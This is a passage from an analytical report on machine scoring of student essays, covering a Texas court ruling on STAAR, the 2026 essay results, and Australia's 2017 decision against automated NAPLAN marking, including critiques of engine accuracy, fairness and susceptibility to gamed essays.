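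Farris thought it unfair to reject a claim for lack of expert evidence when the districts had never had access to the data an expert would study. Morath's agency held most of that data. Farris accepted that discovery might reveal nothing wrong with the tests, but she would have sent this one claim back so that the districts could check for problems.

The majority replied that the districts' request was not limited. The districts wanted spreadsheets of rescore requests from 2021 to 2024, two years of essay and fifth-grade science scores, and student growth results, with breakdowns by school and type of student. Chief Justice Scott Brister called this "fishing in a pond containing millions of test answers".

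Farris had the better argument about the statistics, because the districts could not compare human and machine scores on the same essays without the state's records. But that doesn't fully explain why they had no expert. TEA's study of the engine, which used spring 2023 answers, had been public since March 2024, and a specialist could have testified about its methods.

The majority also reasoned that state law did not specify whether people or machines should score STAAR. The law required an independent body to decide whether the tests were valid and reliable, and the advisory committee had done so. By this reasoning, Morath could have been acting lawfully even if the engine made serious mistakes, so better data might not have overcome the argument. Farris objected that neither side had argued this point. Morath's own lawyers had argued instead that the legislature had left the decision about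 reliability to him.

### What the ruling did not decide

The court found that the districts had offered no competent evidence that the engine was unreliable, and that Morath had not exceeded his authority. It did not find that the engine was accurate, and the judges did not compare essays with their scores or rule on the December 2023 zeros. Brister wrote that courts can decide only whether the rating system is legal, "not whether it is wise or fair".

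The ruling also left one of the districts' requests unexamined when it dismissed the case. Besides asking the court to block the ratings, the districts had asked it to make the state rescore every machine-scored answer by hand at no cost to schools. Farris argued that this request still mattered after the ratings came out, because a student's score can be wrong whether or not the state publishes a rating.

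### What Texas law now requires

During the 2025 regular session, lawmakers considered replacing STAAR with three shorter tests spread over the school year. The Texas Tribune reported that the bill failed because the chambers disagreed about the rating system. The Senate wanted to let the commissioner appoint a conservator to oversee any district that sued. The House wanted to keep lawsuits possible but have courts handle them quickly, without delaying the ratings.

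House Bill 8, the later law that replaces STAAR, contains the rule on human rescoring for students just below a performance level. The court had found nothing in state law about scoring essays by hand or machine, so this may be the first Texas law on the subject.

The law seems to allow the state to keep using an engine, since the requirement would make little sense if people had to score every essay in the first place. Whether the law also sets an accuracy standard for the engine, or a minimum share of answers that people must score, is unclear. The promise that people will score at least 25% comes from TEA.

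### The third-grade essays of 2026

The argument over zeros resumed when TEA released the spring 2026 results. In *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, a post for a Texas teachers' association, Cave (2026) reported that about half of third-graders scored zero on the essay. The rest scored between 1 and 8 out of a possible 10. She took the figures from the state's online research portal.

The agency's main presentation of the 2026 results gives performance levels but not essay scores, so Cave's figures can't be checked against it. It does show that poor essay scores had little effect on third-graders' overall results. The share who met grade level in reading fell by one point, to 49%, while the share in the top level rose from 22% to 24%. If Cave's figures are right, the children in the top level got there without a 9 or 10 on the essay.

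If half of the essays got zero, that would be a clear increase from spring 2024, when about 38% of third-grade essays did, counting the automatic zeros. High scores were already rare that year. A total of 9 or 10 requires at least 5 out of 6 for Ideas, and human scorers gave only 6% of the sampled essays an Ideas score that high.

If the number of 9s and 10s in 2026 was truly zero, the engine can't be the only reason, because people also scored a random sample of essays. In 2024, that sample included about 30,000 third-grade essays. If people had given a 9 or 10 to 1% of a similar sample in 2026, about 300 children would have received one. If none did, human scorers also found no essay worth a 9, which would suggest that the question, the rubric or the scorers' training contributed.

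But the portal may round its percentages. About 357,000 third-graders wrote an essay in English in 2024, so with rounding, nearly 1,800 of them could get a particular score and the portal would still show 0%. In that case, the engine could be at fault. Suppose people gave a 9 or 10 to 3% of the randomly sampled essays and the engine never gave either score. Only about 0.3% of all essays would have a 9 or 10 from the random sample, and the portal would show 0%.

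TEA could resolve this by publishing the human and engine scores for the 2026 sample, as it did for 2024. It does not seem to have publicly explained the third-grade scores. In the statement that Cave quoted, Morath praised the gains in mathematics and middle school reading but did not mention the essay. Cave listed the essay question, the rubric and the expectations for eight- and nine-year-olds ahead of machine scoring among her concerns. She expected the results to come up at a House committee hearing later that summer.

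### The September 2026 rating changes

TEA raised school ratings in September 2026 because of the review of short typed answers, which the engine had not scored. The Texas Tribune reported that content experts reviewed more than 1.6 million tests from grades 6 to 8 and English I. Scores rose on about 1.7% of them, and no student lost credit.

Few ratings changed as a result, but five districts and nine campuses moved up a letter grade. Central Middle School in Galveston rose six points to 75, up from a D. The Southwest district's overall rating rose from 79 to 80, which was enough for a B.

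## Why Australia decided against machine scoring of NAPLAN writing

Australia almost started machine scoring more than five years before Texas. Its national testing authority planned to use an engine it had picked on the 2018 writing tests, but education ministers rejected the plan in December 2017. The authority's own studies had found that engines matched human scores about as well as a second person did, so poor agreement can't explain the decision.

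### The plan to mark every essay twice

NAPLAN, the National Assessment Program – Literacy and Numeracy, tests students in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9. In the writing test, students write either a story or a persuasive piece. Markers, as Australians call scorers, give separate scores for ten criteria: audience, text structure, ideas, persuasive devices (or character and setting, for a story), vocabulary, cohesion, paragraphing, sentence structure, punctuation and spelling. The ten scores add up to the total.

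The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA) oversees the NAPLAN tests, and each state and territory marks its own students' work. Marking about 900,000 pieces of writing took several months, so teachers got the results too late to make much use of them that year. ACARA was moving the tests online, where computers could score all but the writing immediately. It expected machine scoring to return writing scores in three weeks instead of three months, according to RMIT ABC Fact Check's *Fact file* (2017).

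ACARA chose CRASE, an engine from the American company Pacific Metrics. The topic changes with every test, so the company would retrain the engine each year on about 1,000 marked essays. In 2018 the engine and a person would both mark every essay written online, and a senior marker would settle any differences.

If the two sets of scores matched well enough, ACARA would ask ministers to make the engine the main marker. People would then mark 10% of essays as a check, along with any writing the engine couldn't recognise. The Independent Education Union, which represents staff in non-government schools, reported that ACARA was aiming for full automation by 2020 (IEU). The system would have been much like the one Texas adopted later, although the published plan doesn't mention sending people the essays that the engine scored with low confidence.

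### Four engines and one topic

The plan began with a small study, ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015). Students in all four year levels had typed persuasive essays on the same topic, and two people had marked each one. ACARA gave four companies 1,014 of the essays (1,017 by Measurement Incorporated's count) with both sets of scores. The companies then scored another 339 essays without seeing the human scores.

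Three of the engines learned from the marked essays: CRASE, Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor and Measurement Incorporated's PEG, which Utah was using at the time. The fourth, the Lexile Writing Analyser from MetaMetrics, instead rated the complexity of each essay's language on a single scale, and MetaMetrics then converted that rating into ten criterion scores.

This table compares the correlation between the two people's scores with the correlations between the first person's scores and each engine's:

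| Criterion | Two people | First person and the four engines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Audience | 0.83 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Text structure | 0.81 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Ideas | 0.79 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Persuasive devices | 0.74 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Vocabulary | 0.75 | 0.77–0.82 |
| Cohesion | 0.67 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Paragraphing | 0.79 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Sentence structure | 0.78 | 0.72–0.79 |
| Punctuation | 0.77 | 0.64–0.76 |
| Spelling | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 |

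ACARA concluded that all four engines did as well as human markers or better. That is fair for most of the criteria but slightly overstates how well the engines did on the total score. The QWK between the two human markers' totals was 0.79, while the engines averaged about 0.76 and beat 0.79 in only one of eight comparisons.

ACARA also reported that none of the differences was statistically significant because the 95% confidence intervals all overlapped. However, two of the punctuation intervals did not overlap: 0.71 to 0.81 for the two people, and 0.58 to 0.70 for one engine and the first person. Overlapping intervals are also weak evidence of equal quality when the sample is small. The interval for the two people's total scores, 0.63 to 0.87, was so wide that an engine could be noticeably worse and its interval would still overlap.

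The mix of ages also made it easier to get high correlations. Median scores rose from 19.2 in Year 3 to 33.3 in Year 9, so a program could put many essays in roughly the right order just by guessing the writer's age. Suppose the four year levels were equally common and scores within each had a standard deviation of 6. If the medians are close to the averages, the variance between year levels is about 29 and the variance within them is 36. A program that gave every essay the average score for its year level would then correlate with the human scores at:

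√[29 ÷ (29 + 36)] ≈ 0.67

Two human markers agreed no better than that on cohesion. Pooling essays from different year levels raises human agreement too, so it doesn't necessarily favour the engines. But it hides how well the engines could tell a strong Year 3 essay from a weak one.

### The American demonstration

ACARA supported its case for machine scoring with a 2012 demonstration in the United States, sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. In a 2015 answer to a question from the Senate, ACARA cited American research as "compelling evidence" that automated scoring worked for this kind of writing. It also promised to test scoring engines on NAPLAN topics with Australian students.

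This was the nine-engine test whose results Ohio's legislators later reviewed. It used 22,029 essays on eight topics from six state tests, and companies supplied eight of the engines. In its 2015 study, ACARA wrote that the scores from every engine had agreed with the human markers' scores more often than the markers had agreed with each other.

In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017), Les Perelman, the retired MIT writing director, compared the Lexile engine's results with those of two human markers. On the first topic, the two markers gave the same score 64% of the time, while Lexile matched the human score 31% of the time. On the seventh, the figures were 28% and 7%. Across all the topics and four measures of agreement, Lexile did better than the markers in only 2 of 36 comparisons. Lexile was the weakest engine in the demonstration, but it was also one of the four that ACARA tested.

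Perelman had broader objections to the demonstration. The organisers' agreement with the companies barred the researchers from testing whether human and machine scores differed significantly, and two companies refused to release their scores. He also objected that the pieces in five of the eight sets were short, averaging 99 to 173 words. That objection is weaker for the youngest Australian students, because the Year 3 essays in ACARA's study averaged only 118 words.

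His most technical objection concerned the four topics on which the engines did best. The official human score for each essay on these topics was the higher of the two markers' scores. The researchers compared the engines with that score but compared the two markers with each other.

This could favour an engine. If two people score a borderline essay independently, and each is equally likely to give it a 2 or a 3, they agree half the time. The official score is the higher of the two, so it is 3 unless both give a 2. A program that always gives such essays a 3 would match the official score 75% of the time, and would seem much more reliable than a second person without judging the writing any better.

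Mark Shermis, who led the demonstration and later advised Ohio, disputed how much this mattered. But his peer-reviewed 2014 account of the results was more cautious than the two earlier versions, and ACARA cited only the earlier ones. Perelman also pointed out that only two of the eight topics used a total of separate criterion scores, as NAPLAN does, and the engines did poorly on both.

An engine may still be able to mark NAPLAN essays. ACARA's results on Australian essays were better evidence than the American results, and more favourable to the engines. But ACARA's misreporting of a well-known study gave people a reason to doubt its other claims.

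### Can an engine judge ideas?

The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union that opposed computer marking, commissioned Perelman's review. Perelman explained in *Reports and media coverage* that the union asked him to respond to ACARA's claim that computer marking was valid and reliable. He was therefore writing for one side, but anyone can check much of his criticism against the published figures.

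Perelman accused ACARA of ignoring a large body of research critical of machine scoring. In 2010, a group that included senior staff at Pearson and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, had conceded that engines couldn't assess creativity or irony and weren't good at judging the logic of an argument. NAPLAN scores writing on audience, ideas and persuasive devices, so Perelman argued that an engine couldn't mark some of its most important criteria.

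ACARA could answer that the engines had matched people on those criteria. But an engine can predict the score for "ideas" without following the argument, because students with good ideas often write longer and more complex sentences too. In ACARA's technical report, Measurement Incorporated listed the features its engine used for "ideas", which included complex phrases, readability, clichés, and words and topics that often appeared in essays with high scores.

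Perelman noted that the Lexile engine did well at scoring audience and ideas even though it had no information about the topic. He thought this cast doubt on the study, but it may also mean that the ten human scores mostly rise and fall together. In that case, one good measure of overall writing ability would predict all ten fairly well.

A good prediction of scores might be enough for a national average, but it is less useful to a teacher who wants to know what a student should work on. NAPLAN reports the ten criteria separately for this purpose. A guide for Victorian schools describes a school where about 60% of Year 3 students scored only 1 for character and setting, when the usual score was 2. If an engine bases that score partly on vocabulary and sentence length, it might give adequate scores to a class of fluent writers whose characters are thin.

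Perelman also worried about fairness. ETS had found that its engine, e-rater, gave Mandarin speakers higher scores than human markers did, in some cases by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, and gave some African American students lower scores. ACARA hadn't tested e-rater, so these results don't show that the four engines it did test were biased. But ACARA's sample was too small to check for bias. If spread evenly, its 339 essays come to about 85 per year level (Perelman's figure of 110 is an arithmetic error), and each language group within a year level would have fewer.

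### What nonsense essays prove

Perelman's best-known argument rests on BABEL, a program he developed with three students from Harvard and MIT to generate nonsense essays. A user enters up to three topic words, and the program strings long, rare words into sentences that look grammatical, occasionally adding a synonym for one of the topics. E-rater and another engine, IntelliMetric, gave these essays high scores.

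This proves that a meaningless essay can get a high score from those engines, but it doesn't show how often they give real students' essays the wrong score. Engines reward long words and sentences because these usually go with good writing in the essays they learn from. BABEL produces long words without good writing, which most children would find hard to do. If one student in 1,000 handed in a BABEL-style essay and the engine scored every such essay too high, it could still score the other 999 accurately.

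The test also didn't include any of ACARA's four engines. Perelman wrote that he used e-rater for his examples because other companies no longer gave academic researchers access. A Pearson executive had told a reporter that Perelman wanted access only to show why the engine didn't work. The lack of access makes the gap in his evidence easier to excuse, but it also kept outsiders from checking whether the newer engines had the same weakness.

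Perelman thought the greater danger was what schools would teach. If long words and long sentences raise scores, teachers under pressure may encourage them. There is some evidence that test-takers adapt in this way. ETS researchers suggested that coaching might explain the high machine scores of test-takers from mainland China, who may have been inserting memorised passages. These test-takers were adults taking university admission and language tests, so eight-year-olds might behave differently.

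Students might write differently once they know that a machine will mark them. Ordinary agreement figures can't show whether they would, because the figures come from essays written for human readers. In 2015 ACARA promised to study whether automated scoring would change how students wrote and how teachers taught.

### The larger trial

ACARA expanded its research in 2016, before Perelman complained that it had never carried out the larger studies it promised. RMIT ABC Fact Check reported that the results of that research were due in November 2017, a month before the ministers met.

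Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz's *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program* tested only CRASE but used about 11,700 essays on 12 topics, including four for stories. It kept a third of the essays on each topic for the final test. For each criterion, its limits for exact agreement, QWK and standardised mean difference were almost the same as those Texas later adopted.

CRASE passed 334 of 360 checks, or 93%. The checks covered three measures for each of ten criteria on 12 topics. Nine of the 26 failures came from one story topic that human markers had also found difficult. The company had only 200 to 240 training essays for each of eight topics, so more data might have prevented some of the other failures.

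Most of the clear problems were in areas that seem easy for a computer, such as paragraphing and punctuation. On one story topic, CRASE and the expert marker had a QWK of 0.58 for paragraphing, compared with 0.72 for another human marker and the expert. But for ideas on the same topic, CRASE gave the same score as the expert 69% of the time, compared with 59% for the other human marker.

Other results support the critics. On a persuasive topic for younger students, the expert gave about 2% of the essays 5 out of 6 for audience, while CRASE gave none of them a 5. Lazendic and colleagues attribute this to the small number of top scores in the human marking. They are probably right, but an exceptional young writer would still have lost a point. CRASE's ten scores were also more strongly correlated with each other than the human scores were, which would make them less useful for identifying a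 student's particular weakness.

The trial included a more realistic version of the BABEL test. ACARA altered existing essays to make 84 new ones, with changes to vocabulary, sentence construction, punctuation and length. It expected 46 of the changes to raise the engine's score:

| Altered essays meant to score higher | Number |
|---|---:|
| Higher score from both CRASE and a person | 5 |
| Higher score from CRASE only | 6 |
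| Higher score from a person only | 5 |
| Higher score from neither | 30 |
| Total | 46 |

CRASE was about as easy to fool as a human marker. One trick, repeating the same paragraphs many times in a short, good essay, raised CRASE's score but not the human score. ACARA planned to send essays with signs of such tricks to expert markers.

Two features of the test made CRASE look more resistant than it may have been. Some of the altered essays were among those used to train it. The test also counted a change in the total score only if it exceeded four points, because human scores often vary by that much. But in the 2015 study, the median Year 9 student scored only 2.5 points more than the median Year 7 student. A trick that added four points would therefore have been well worth teaching, but the test would not have counted it.

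The trial also didn't cover everything ministers might reasonably have wanted to know. The sample was still too small to compare groups of students, and the students may have tried less hard because they weren't taking the real test. ACARA had promised to study the effect on teaching, but the report gives no results on it.

Human markers also flag writing that suggests a child is being abused or may self-harm. A prototype filter picked up most, but not all, of the essays that people had flagged, and Lazendic and colleagues wrote that it needed more work. If the engine became the main marker, no person would read most of the essays that the filter missed.

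### How the decision was made

In 2017, federal, state and territory education ministers agreed in principle to mark the 2018 online essays twice. A panel of measurement experts called ACARA's first study "technically sound", though the panel's listed members included Goran Lazendic, a senior manager at ACARA. John Hattie, an education researcher at the University of Melbourne, told RMIT ABC Fact Check that computers were five to six times more accurate than people, but neither ACARA study supports a figure that high.

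The union released Perelman's review that October. In it, he called ACARA's study "so methodologically flawed and so massively incomplete" that it couldn't justify any use of machine scoring for NAPLAN. Parent, principal and teacher groups in New South Wales then issued a joint statement asking the state's education minister to delay the online tests until at least 2020 and to reject "robot marking", even alongside a teacher or in a trial.

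The minister, Rob Stokes, agreed with them. On 7 December, shortly before the ministers' meeting, the Sydney Morning Herald reported that he found it "preposterous" to suggest that machines could do a better job than people. According to the IEU, he called the idea a direct attack on the teaching profession.

Stanley Rabinowitz, who ran ACARA's testing programme, was still defending the plan that month. He stressed that a person would mark every essay and that the computer's scores would serve as a comparison (The Educator's *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped*).

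In December, the ministers, meeting as the Education Council, decided not to use automated scoring for NAPLAN writing. They published no summary of the meeting at the time, and the public learned of the decision only in late January 2018, when the council's chair, Susan Close, released a statement. She said any change would depend on further research and a new council decision.

ACARA accepted the decision but told iTnews that automated scoring could still be a viable option. It said the decision was meant to "allay" the concerns of some of the people involved (*Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans*). Maurie Mulheron, president of the NSW Teachers Federation, warned teachers to stay alert because education companies wouldn't easily give up on the idea (*Robo-Marking offline…for now*).

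### Evidence, trust and politics

The council didn't publish detailed reasons, so any account of its thinking is partly guesswork. But the evidence justified refusing full automation, because ACARA hadn't shown that CRASE treated different groups of students fairly and didn't know how schools would respond. Perelman was right that a national test needed answers to those questions first.

The gaps in the evidence are a weaker reason for rejecting the 2018 trial. Every student would still have had a human score, and a senior marker would have settled disagreements. The trial would also have filled many of those gaps by providing results from the real test and enough essays to compare groups of students. Perelman opposed even a trial, partly because students who knew a machine was involved might tailor their writing to it. ACARA could have avoided that problem by running the engine on the essays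 after releasing the results, as Texas later did with its spring 2023 answers. There is no sign that ministers considered this option.

Trust probably mattered more. The companies kept their algorithms secret, and ACARA didn't release the technical report on its 2015 study until October 2017, after RMIT ABC Fact Check asked about it. The Independent Education Union complained that nobody had consulted teachers. Since 2015 ACARA had been presenting the engines as good enough to mark the tests, though it had not yet run the experiment meant to prove it. People who already doubted ACARA could easily see a trial as the first step in carrying out a decision it had already made.

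Politics affected the timing. The move to online testing was also controversial, and the joint statement objected to both it and machine scoring. ACARA needed the states' cooperation because they do the marking, and the minister in the largest state had publicly refused. Dropping machine scoring let ministers make a concession to critics while keeping the online tests.

### NAPLAN marking in 2026

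People still mark NAPLAN writing. According to *Writing marker information*, from the Victorian Curriculum and Assessment Authority, markers in Victoria need a teaching degree and work from home, and they earned $59.95 an hour in 2026. At least 10–15% of each marker's work is marked a second time, and group leaders also reread some of it.

Because each essay needs ten scores, markers finish only 8 to 10 essays an hour, compared with the 38 that Pearson once reported for Texas essays. Victoria expects to mark about 300,000 essays in 2027. At nine an hour, this would take roughly 33,000 hours and cost about $2 million at the 2026 rate, not counting training, supervision and second markings.

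New South Wales also used human markers in 2025, who worked either at home or at a centre in a Sydney racecourse. Pearson's *NAPLAN Marking FAQ Page* (2025) sets out the arrangements for them, which shows that the company now helps to organise the human marking. ACARA once tested Pearson's scoring engine.

Writing is still slow to mark, the delay that prompted the machine-scoring project. ACARA (2026) planned to give schools preliminary results for everything except writing by the end of April and the full results from June. But NAPLAN now takes place in March instead of May, so teachers get writing results earlier in the school year.

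Unlike Australia, New Zealand has adopted machine marking, which its qualifications authority introduced for a Year 10 writing test in 2025 after a trial with 36,000 learners found 80% agreement with human markers. Human markers would check at least 20,000 pieces of work on both sides of the pass mark, and their scores would count (Otago Daily Times' *AI exam-marking on way for year 10 writing tests*). Unlike the Texas rule for essays just below a performance level, this check can also catch students who passed because the machine scored their work too high.

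By 2026 the number of human check markers for New Zealand's reading, writing and mathematics tests had fallen from 100 to 34. A paper for the secondary teachers' union argued that teachers learn a lot from marking and should stay in control of it (*Otago Daily Times*, "AI should assist teachers, not replace them").

Australian ministers don't appear to have reopened the question of machine scoring, and their recent discussions have been about handwriting. After a briefing on the 2026 tests, they asked officials for advice on holding the writing test with pen and paper, according to the Australian Department of Education. They have since agreed that Year 5 students will write by hand from 2028, as Year 3 students already do, but they haven't decided about Years 7 and 9 (Head Topics' *Year 5 NAPLAN writing tests to return to pen and paper*). An engine like CRASE needs typed text, so someone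 would have to convert handwritten essays to text before it could score them.
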